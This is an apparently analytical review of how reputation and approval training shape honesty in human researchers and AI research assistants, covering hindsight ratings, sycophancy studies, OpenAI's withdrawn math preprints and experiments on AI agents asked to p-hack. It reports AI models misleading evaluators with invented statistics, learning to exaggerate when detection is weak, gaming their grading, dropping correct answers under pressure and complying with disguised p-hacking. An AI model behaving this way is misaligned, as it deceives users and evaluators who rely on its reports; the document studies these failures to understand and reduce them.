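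The silence matters because authors often know about problems in their work that readers cannot discover. Rohrer and colleagues also invited psychologists to publish statements about findings they no longer trusted, and received 13. Simine Vazire admitted that she ran many more analyses for a 2010 article than it reported, and picked the results that made the most striking contrast. Christopher Chabris admitted that he tried several rules for removing outliers from a study of chess masters and kept an uncommon one that suited the hypothesis.

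Survey respondents who had not gone public, though, gave other reasons more often than reputation. Among them, 68% did not feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need correcting, and 33% worried about their coauthors' feelings, while 24% worried about how others would see the admission. These answers may understate concern for reputation, since some people may not like to admit that they care about their image, and "not sure enough" is a convenient reason for someone who would rather not check. Still, if the answers are roughly right, an author with no reputation to protect would face most of the same obstacles.

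The fear also seems exaggerated. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary researcher who publishes an interesting result and then fails to replicate it. When the researcher published the failure, ratings of their ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of their ethics by 0.44. When the researcher dismissed the failure, the ratings fell by 0.34 and 0.29. A sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers. But they also thought that a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring, certain results, so honesty might still hurt a scientist's career even if colleagues respect it.

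Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, had 281 published scientists imagine a failed replication either of their own work or of someone else's. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who imagined their own failure rated the damage to their reputation at 2.87, while the rest rated the damage to the other scientist's at 2.24. Admitting the error reduced the rating for the other scientist from 2.38 to 2.09. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm. However, participants who imagined their own failure predicted what "other scientists" would think, while the rest reported what they themselves would think. Participants may simply have considered themselves kinder than their colleagues.

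*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* suggests that the worry may be well founded, since people in Ebersole and colleagues' survey thought less of a researcher after someone else failed to replicate the work. But they rated the researcher higher than at the start if the researcher accepted that the original result might be wrong. Similarly, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that a retraction reduced citations to an author's earlier work, but not when the authors had reported the error themselves.

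### When exaggeration pays

A simple inequality shows how the prospect of exposure could keep someone honest. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose exaggerating a result brings a gain $g$, the chance of exposure is $p$, and exposure causes a loss $L$. The loss comes later, so the researcher gives it less weight, multiplying it by a discount $d$. Someone who considers nothing else will refrain from exaggerating when

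$$g < p \times d \times L$$

Let $g = 1$, $p = 0.2$ and $L = 10$. If exposure takes five years and each year of delay reduces the weight on the loss by 10%, then $d = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.59 × 10 = 1.18, which is more than the gain, so honesty is the better choice. If exposure takes ten years, $d$ falls to about 0.35 and the expected loss to 0.70, which is less than the gain from exaggerating.

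An assistant whose report receives one grade is in a different position, because only detection at the time of grading counts. Suppose an exaggerated report scores 1 point more than an honest one if the evaluator misses the exaggeration, and 3 points less if the evaluator catches it. If the chance of detection is $q$, the average advantage of exaggerating is

$$(1 - q) \times 1 - q \times 3 = 1 - 4q$$

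This is positive whenever $q$ is below 25%, and training will then reinforce exaggeration. A replication that refutes the report five years later makes no difference, however much harm the error has done.

Developers could compensate for weak detection with a heavier penalty. With a penalty of 9 points instead of 3, exaggeration raises the assistant's expected score only when the chance of detection is below 10%. But evaluators sometimes mistake a true and striking result for an exaggeration, and a heavy penalty would teach the assistant to play down real effects.

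Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so an assistant can come to exaggerate without considering its chances of getting caught. It may also fail to adjust when those chances change. A researcher who hears that a rival plans to replicate a study might tone down the draft, but an assistant will tend to keep writing in whatever way scored well in training, unless training also taught it to distinguish closely checked work from the rest.

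### Whether anyone else has a long-term stake

The companies that make assistants do have reputations, however. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), OpenAI said that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. A company that makes such a promise could damage its reputation if the results are wrong.

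A model's reputation should be more fragile than a person's in one respect. All copies of a model share the same weights, so an error by one copy is evidence about every other copy, whereas a scientist's misconduct is much weaker evidence about a colleague. Azoulay and colleagues' account of reputation implies that one exposed fabrication should lower all users' trust in everything the model has written.

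Users can also switch to another product if they notice errors, but someone who successfully publishes a false positive result from the assistant has no reason to switch. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't correct many of the errors that the evaluator misses. It also changes the assistant's behaviour only if the developer changes the training or instructions in response.

Developers can train later models on known failures, which is the nearest thing to a lasting consequence for the assistant. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term *correction lag* for the time feedback takes to change a system's behaviour, and notes that this lag is substantial for any method that relies on retraining. Until then, the old model keeps making the same mistake. The paper also recommends testing a corrected system on related questions, because it can memorise a single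 correction without generalising from it. For example, a model trained on one report with hidden subgroup analyses might learn to disclose subgroups but still hide discarded outcome measures.

Retraining can correct every copy of a model at once, while a retraction mainly affects the people involved. But retraining works only after someone has found the error. The threat of exposure can stop a person from making a false claim in the first place, whereas retraining prevents only errors similar to ones that evaluators already know about.

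### Ratings given in hindsight

Developers could bring later consequences into training by having evaluators wait before they rate an output. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this without the wait. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer could not. In ordinary training, an evaluator rated the conversation as soon as the customer decided. In the alternative, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulated the outcome before the evaluator gave a rating. The evaluator might learn, for instance, that the customer's new television lacked the 8K resolution they needed.

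Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at a good price. Under ordinary training the customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero. In one example the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

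The evaluators in training were language models, so the team then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings could not have identified the better one.

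The method can work with an imperfect simulator because the simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot therefore cannot improve its score by making the evaluator too optimistic about the purchase. Simulating the outcome avoids the delay and ought to help with research too. An evaluator grading a report on the tutoring scheme might first see a simulated follow-up, in which another city adopts the scheme for older girls and attendance does not change.

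But the shopping experiment had a table of each product's true features, and open research questions have no such table. A simulator trained on the early ego depletion papers would probably predict that new studies would confirm their findings. Training would then not reward the assistant for misleading its evaluator, but the assistant and evaluator would still share the literature's bias. Developers could get real hindsight by hiding half of a dataset from the assistant and checking the assistant's findings against the hidden half before grading the report. This would expose many false positives that came from trying too many specifications, but not errors that affect the whole dataset, such as a badly worded survey question.

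Hindsight ratings may also penalise false positives more reliably than false negatives. When a report claims an effect, people may act on it and find out that it was wrong, but when a report misses a real effect, the project usually ends there, so the error is less likely to be found. Similarly, participants in Liang and colleagues' human study who bought nothing received no further information. Training on hindsight ratings could therefore make an assistant too ready to report null results, which would reverse the human bias instead of removing it.

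Work on delayed ratings from real users is at an early stage. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation and then to reconsider after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, who reconsidered 71 of them. When they changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them, often after checking the answer against other sources. With so few participants, six rated qualities and a p-value of 0.045 for trust, this is only a hint that immediate ratings are too generous. The team did not use the ratings to train a model.

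*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning from what users do. A returned item or a cancelled booking can reveal a problem that the user could not see at first, and people do not return things to be polite. The paper leaves open whether this would work over a long period. Researchers have few equivalents of returning an item. The closest is probably a failed replication, but a replication may take years and usually nobody attempts one.

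### Whether assistants admit errors more readily

The AI agents described earlier often kept their original answers when the evidence contradicted them or was missing, so an author can evidently stick to a wrong answer without having a reputation to defend. Without human results on the same tasks, we cannot tell whether assistants admit mistakes more or less readily than researchers do.

Training can also have the same effect as the fear of embarrassment. If evaluators mark down reports that mention a failed analysis, the assistant will learn not to mention it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried removing that penalty. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it for a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions, and they rewarded this account only for honesty, so a confession could not lower the answer's score. The model often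 confessed to misbehaviour that its answer had concealed, and training modestly improved the honesty of these accounts. Universities would find it hard to offer researchers the same guarantee, because colleagues could still remember an admission.

A sycophantic assistant may apologise whenever a user objects, even if the assistant was right. A researcher who dislikes a null result could then make the assistant abandon it by expressing doubt. A fair test would therefore have to count how often an assistant withdraws correct results as well as how often it admits real errors.

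An assistant may also have less opportunity to notice its mistakes. Julia Strand, who contributed to Rohrer and colleagues' project, found a timing error in a published experiment while trying to replicate and extend it. Tal Yarkoni came to see an old paper as p-hacked after learning more statistics. An assistant's work typically ends when it delivers the report, and it will not return to the question years later unless somebody asks. But if the user has kept the data and the trace log, a newer model could recheck hundreds of old reports with little effort, and it would have no coauthor whose feelings it might hurt.

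### OpenAI's withdrawn papers

A mathematics release by OpenAI in October 2026 shows how quickly corrections can happen when no individual author's career depends on a paper. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A Chinese report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that OpenAI explained the flaw in each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, for example by repairing proofs and clarifying assumptions.

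Human authors and journals are usually slower to withdraw papers. Science Chronicle (2025) reports a study of retracted COVID-19 papers in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. This comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because a mathematician can find a sign error by reading the proof, while a medical error may be found only when someone examines the raw data or runs another trial. The three withdrawals also include only errors found on the first day, so they give no reliable estimate of how many errors the 722 manuscripts contain.

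OpenAI was also unusually open about its failures. It gave the number of problems attempted, so readers can work out that the model produced results on about 9% of them. Mathematicians rarely say how many problems they tried and failed to solve. But other mathematicians cannot learn from the total which approaches failed, which is the most useful information in a file drawer of unpublished results.

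OpenAI withdrew the papers itself, and it had a reputation to protect and was under hostile scrutiny, so the withdrawals are not evidence that the model admits its errors. 金融界 reports that a group of mathematicians called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao reposted their statement. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot fix, and described this as an iterative process. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI took a similar view, calling the release "The beginning, not the completion".

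Withdrawing a paper did OpenAI little harm, partly because it had released so many. Three withdrawals in a day would seriously embarrass one mathematician, but they were only 0.4% of this release. When each error does the publisher so little harm, it has less reason to check each paper beforehand, and readers have to do more of the checking. In mathematics, software that verifies formal proofs can do much of that work before release. Nobody has a comparable check for a report on whether a tutoring scheme raised attendance, so a policy of easy correction would help only after someone had done the work of finding the mistake.

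## What training on immediate approval rewards

An assistant can have an equivalent of a career motive without being ambitious. Similarly, Smaldino and McElreath argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that research methods that favour false positives can take over a field even if all its researchers are honest. Researchers whose methods produce more publications get more jobs and students, and those students go on to use the same methods in their own labs.

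### Selection without intent

To check this argument, Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 competing labs, none of which cheats. In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and every lab detects 80% of true effects. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no null results. Labs that put in more effort have fewer false positives but finish fewer studies. The table compares a careful lab with a careless one. Its first two rows are settings from the paper, and the rest follow by arithmetic.

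| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each round | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that a study is positive | 12.5% | 26% |
| Publications per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless lab publishes about two and a half times as much, so more new labs copy it. Effort fell steadily in the simulation. It fell more slowly when half of all studies were replications and the original lab's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times its reward for the publication. Careful labs could then do better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the best records of all.

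Journals accepted most of the null results that TESS researchers wrote up, so it is too harsh to assume that journals never publish them. There is some evidence for the selection theory, though. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over the five decades, despite complaints about it. Selection would explain the persistently low power, but so would the cost of recruiting participants.

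Approval training also meets the conditions for selection. The model produces varied responses, which earn different rewards, and its later responses resemble the ones that scored well. Training acts on each output soon after the model writes it, whereas a lab's methods succeed or fail over a career.

The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. If training fully maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, the new probability of each response is

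$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

where $r$ is its reward. Suppose an assistant obscures 10% of the null results it reports, and obscuring one earns an extra point. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the share to 23%. If $\beta$ is 0.5, so that moving away from the original model costs half as much, the share rises to 45%. A habit that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% with $\beta = 1$, and one that the model never shows can't spread at all.

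This calculation does not depend on what the assistant wants or knows. Some current models reason about how they will be graded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "metagaming", but selection does not require it.

### Quality and appeal

Whether selection improves research depends on what the ratings measure. Let a rating be the sum of true quality $T$ and appeal $P$, where appeal covers everything else that pleases the evaluator, such as fluent prose, a tidy story or agreement with the evaluator's views. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high rating that is due to quality is, on average,

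$$\frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(P)}$$

When quality and appeal vary equally, this share is one half, so a report rated 3 points above average is probably 1.5 points better than average. When appeal has twice the standard deviation of quality, the share is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, and the same report is probably 0.6 points better than average.

Selecting on such ratings still improves quality, but less than it seems to. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and appeal has one of 2, the top-rated of 100 drafts will on average be about 1.1 points above the mean in quality and 4.5 points above it in appeal. A reader who judges by the rating will think the improvement in quality is five times as large as it is.

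Independence is the doubtful assumption. An assistant that discloses twenty-nine failed subgroup analyses has written a better report and probably a duller one. If candour generally works like this, quality and appeal are negatively correlated, and the share becomes

$$\frac{\text{var}(T) + \text{cov}(T,P)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(P) + 2\,\text{cov}(T,P)}$$

With the same spreads and a correlation of −0.6, the covariance is −1.2 and the share is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08. Highly rated reports are then slightly worse than average, and training on the ratings makes the assistant worse. Nobody has measured this correlation for research reports, so −0.6 is only an illustration. But even a well-meaning evaluator can produce a negative share if they can't see most of a report's quality and find caveats tedious.

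Ratings reflect quality least when work is hard to check, because quality affects a rating only as far as the evaluator can detect it. A program that crashes gets a lower rating. If a report on the tutoring scheme uses the wrong comparison group, an evaluator with ten minutes and no access to the data will probably rate it the same as a sound one. Differences in quality then add almost nothing to the variation in ratings, while differences in appeal add as much as they do for easily checked work.

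### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effects of training models to earn human approval. They used two tasks with known answers to compare approval with correctness. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and a large set of tests checked whether the program was correct.

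The team recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python. These evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after approval training.

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the model was right. The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong output.

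| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the increase.

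The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or cherry-picked was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own few tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests.

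These were small models from 2023, and the passages were too long to read properly in three minutes, so the percentages don't apply to 2026 assistants. The programming reward also stood in for human judgment, though the team chose it because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The experiment still shows that ordinary training can produce misleading work that no one asked for. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

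### How much agreement earns

Sycophancy is the most studied kind of appeal. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), reported that during reinforcement learning, a model increasingly adjusted its answers and feedback to suit the user but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training should increase agreement with a user's false belief if, among the responses the model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to receive higher rewards than the correcting ones. To see how often that holds, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

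Shapira and colleagues found that correction scored higher than agreement on most questions. They then generated several responses per question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Training on approval can therefore teach honesty when evaluators recognise the error, which is more likely for trivia they can look up than for an open research question.

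Users seem to like agreement in personal matters too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, but they still trusted and preferred that model. The preference may be weaker in research, because a scientist asking about data has more reason to want the truth than someone asking about a quarrel.

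The ratings that developers collect contain a smaller bias than those experiments might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in one from users of a public chatbot site and 1.5 in one designed to capture diverse values. Much of this preference was harmless, because people preferred agreement with true claims. On false moral or interpersonal claims, though, the difference was 23.4 points among the chatbot site's users and −2.3 in the diverse-values dataset. The bias evidently depends a great deal on who rates the responses and what instructions they receive.

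Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, its score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. An audit, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found confounds in the templates of one of the measures, SycEval, although the models the audit tested still gave way at every strength of objection.

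The answer also depends on which behaviour one measures. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that models defer to a claim in the question even before any assistant training. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects comes mostly from later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models without assistant training that could be measured usually kept their answer, while the released models dropped more than half of their weakly held correct answers. Much of this tendency was present after instruction tuning, and preference training then strengthened it in one model family and weakened it in another.

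Approval training is therefore one source of the tendency to agree, and perhaps not the largest in small open models. It could also contribute indirectly, since the example responses used for instruction tuning may come from older models that were themselves trained on preferences. Either way, changing the evaluators would leave part of the problem in place.

The results on objections are the most worrying for research, since a finding with a p-value of 0.06 is the sort of conclusion a model should hold only tentatively. When the user replied with a different answer and gave no reason, the trained models in Yao and colleagues' study switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. Those models had 7–8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so a larger model that reasons before it answers may do better.

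### Where sycophancy has fallen

Some newer models do hold firm. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared how often three models changed correct answers under pressure. A Llama model did so 47–73% of the time, depending on the language and the test. On one test, a Qwen model did so on 64% of questions in English and 10% in Japanese, although its initial answers were more often correct in English. The GPT model held firm in every language. So a developer can train a useful assistant that resists this pressure.

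It is harder to tell whether an improvement on one test carries over to others. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, yet the model still showed a lot of it on a benchmark based on requests for personal advice. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on that benchmark but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which measures whether models give way to factual objections. Of the 70 papers reviewed, 44 studied models that openly endorse a factual error. Only 16 covered selective evidence, omission and similar ways of favouring a user's opinion, which are closer to leaving a null result out of an abstract.

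Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how an assistant can mislead a researcher with only true examples. They asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "even numbers", but most people first guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". An AI agent then gave participants more sequences that fitted the true rule, and they could revise their guess after each one.

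When the sequences were random, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose sequences in its default way. That was about as bad as when the agent was told to confirm the participant's guess (8.4%), and participants' confidence rose by a similar amount. Someone who believes the rule is "up by two" learns nothing from seeing 8-10-12, because the agent chose the example to fit that belief. But if they treat it as independent evidence, they will become more confident, even if they reason perfectly from then on.

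Participants did no worse with an agent that was told to flatter them, but not which sequences to show, than with the default agent (11.8%). This suggests that the choice of examples does more harm than the praise, and that a developer could remove the praise without fixing the choice of examples. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which may have inflated its success rate, and a five-minute puzzle is very different from a research project. Still, an assistant that picks robustness checks in the same way would choose the ones that the user's hypothesis is likely to pass.

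Checkable rewards help where they apply. Shapira and colleagues point out that a test of correctness that favoured agreement would be faulty, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect its evaluators' preferences. Rewarding correctness also worked in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But the benefit doesn't seem to spread to untested behaviour, so a model can learn to solve equations correctly and still tell users that their political views are right. After a final stage of training on checkable rewards, two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied became slightly or substantially more sycophantic in five of six comparisons. In one comparison, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

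### A bias that can change direction

Journals and evaluators differ most in which findings they reward. Editors like significant and surprising results. Smaldino and McElreath expect competition to publish in prestigious journals to select for highly surprising findings, which are more likely to be false. An assistant's evaluator may instead reward the expected finding, much as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study favoured ideas that resembled their own. If the evaluator expects an effect, editors and approval training would both favour finding one. If the evaluator expects a null result, approval training would favour the null, but an editor would still prefer an effect.

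People often want a null result. A sceptic repeating a famous experiment may hope to find no effect. A drug company wants to find no difference in side effects. In the tutoring study, the researchers would like to find that the two groups of pupils had the same attendance before the scheme began, because a difference would weaken the comparison. An assistant that follows expectations would be too quick to report "no difference" in all these cases.

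The direction of the bias can also vary from one user to the next. According to Shapira and colleagues, evaluators pass on a preference for whatever stance the prompt expresses, so training on people from both sides of a debate teaches the model to agree with each side instead of cancelling the bias out. Two labs with opposite theories could give the same dataset to the same assistant and each receive support. Knowing more about the user makes this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers a researcher's earlier papers has good evidence of what they hope to find.

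A different bias would result if evaluators rewarded agreement with their own beliefs instead of the user's. The assistant would then learn the evaluators' consensus and repeat it to everyone, including users who disagree. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses, because that person's mistakes then appear in both the prompt and the ratings, but they haven't tested this.

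Agreement bias would be easy to miss with the usual methods, which check for too many positive results. Suppose half of 100 studies find an effect, and 80 of the 100 users expected one, whether or not their study found it, while the other 20 expected none. If the assistant misreports one in five of the results that contradict the user, 8 nulls are reported as effects and 2 effects as nulls. Ten reports are wrong, but the number of positive results rises only from 50 to 56. If the users had been evenly divided, ten reports would still be wrong and the number of positive results would stay at 50.

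Most researchers test hypotheses they believe, so an agreement bias would probably still produce too many positive results overall. But while journals publish a good number of surprising claims that turn out to be false, approval-trained assistants would tend to suppress surprising findings, whether true or false. A mistaken consensus could therefore last longer.

### Evaluators who reward candour

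Evaluators may not all be hurried and vain. Developers can hire experts who know that a clean story is suspicious and write grading criteria that give points for disclosing failed analyses. Approval training would then teach candour. The evidence on human ratings gives this some support, since one of the three datasets had almost no bias towards agreement.

The evidence on grading criteria is also fairly reassuring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by only about 3 percentage points, even though the team had chosen them to encourage it. Some values picked at random increased it, while others reduced it. Most rubrics therefore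 probably do little harm, although a badly worded one can be harmful.

Using careful evaluators solves less of the problem. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one reward model imitated people who judged answers with no time limit. False approvals rose by 24 points, almost exactly as much as with the reward model built from casual chatbot ratings. Experts might do better than those judges, but they also have firmer opinions about their field. Someone who has worked on ego depletion for ten years is well qualified to grade a report on it but is also likely to think that a null result means the experimenter made a mistake.

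Punishing concealment may also remove only the obvious cases. For example, evaluators might compare a candid report with each of ten versions that play down a null result. They might choose each of nine subtle versions 60% of the time, but a blatant tenth only 1% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, each subtle version then scores about 0.4 points above the candid report, and the blatant one scores 4.6 below it. The ten versions average below the candid report, so mild training would reduce concealment overall. Stronger training would favour the nine subtle versions over both the blatant one and the candid report. Similarly, after training, the programs in Wen and colleagues' study had fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

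Grading criteria have the same weakness if the grader sees only the report. An assistant can earn points for "discusses limitations" by mentioning the sample size and calling for further research, which nearly every paper does. A grader who also sees the trace log could check for failed analyses that the report leaves out.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they acknowledge that neutrality is hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. It also ensures only that the model will be no more sycophantic than it was before preference training, which is a weak guarantee if most of the sycophancy was already there.

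Penalising agreement can also go too far. Anthropic reported that sycophancy had fallen in Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging or dismissive, had increased slightly. In research, that could mean an assistant that doubts every positive result and is rewarded for rigour. Developers could guard against both errors by training on simulated datasets, some with a planted effect and some without. For half the datasets of each kind, they would tell the assistant to expect an effect. The grader would know the right answer, so neither agreement nor scepticism would be rewarded for its own sake. This would make part of reporting results checkable, although an assistant might still behave differently on real data, where the answer isn't known in advance.

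## Experiments on AI analysts asked for a particular result

Most of the sycophancy experiments described so far tested models in conversation or on short questions. Several teams have since tested AI analysts, agents that receive data and a hypothesis, run their own analysis and write the conclusion. An AI analyst can please its user in more ways than a chatbot can. It can choose a specification that favours the hypothesis, leave out results that contradict it, or analyse the data well and then overstate the findings.

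In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, AI agents that write and run code, for a significant result. The team gave them the data behind four published papers with null or near-null results, so a strong positive finding would suggest that something had gone wrong. The 640 runs covered two framings of the task and four levels of pressure. The agents resisted overt requests for p-hacking but complied more often when a request presented the search for a significant result as legitimate research practice.

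Respectable requests are probably also more common, because a researcher who hopes for a positive result will rarely tell an assistant to p-hack and may sincerely think of the extra analyses as thoroughness. An assistant that refuses only what it recognises as misconduct will therefore accept many requests that amount to p-hacking.

### Estimates and verdicts

Pressure from a user can distort the estimates in a report or the verdict, which is the conclusion stated in words. An AI analyst can change the specification until the estimate looks better. It can also leave the estimate alone and write a verdict that the estimate does not support, such as "the tutoring scheme raised attendance" when the estimated rise is 0.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.4. In the second case, a reader who checks the tables can still find the problem.

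It is harder to judge a hypothesis correctly when the analyst has run many specifications. If 10 of 50 specifications show a significant rise in attendance, 38 show nothing clear and two show a significant fall, it isn't obvious whether the hypothesis is supported. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that this question matters more as AI makes such analyses easy, and warns that the answers could lose a lot of nuance. An analyst can limit its freedom by writing a decision rule in advance, such as "support the hypothesis if at least four of the six outcomes are significant in the predicted direction".

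Human researchers' conclusions also depart from their estimates. In one project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used this project as the human benchmark for an experiment on AI analysts.

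### A stated belief and an explicit instruction

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration data to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent wrote a plan, carried it out and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. The standard instructions included an earlier study's finding of no general effect, and required the agents to follow their plans, report failed models and not tune the results.

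The team ran each agent 20 times with these instructions alone. In another 20 runs, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In a further 20, they told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
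|---|---|---|
| Support verdicts, standard instructions | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Support verdicts, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Support verdicts, told to select supportive results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates significantly supporting the hypothesis, standard instructions | 19% | 23% |
| Estimates significantly supporting the hypothesis, told to select supportive results | 26% | 25% |

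The stated belief made no detectable difference to the estimates. In both agents the average effect moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The human teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The verdicts of these two groups did not differ in the same way, since two of 24 teams in each concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

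It is less certain that a stated belief has no effect on an AI analyst's verdict. Claude Code's increase from two support verdicts to five could easily be due to chance, but an experiment with 20 runs per condition would usually fail to detect a real increase in the rate of support verdicts from 10% to 30%.

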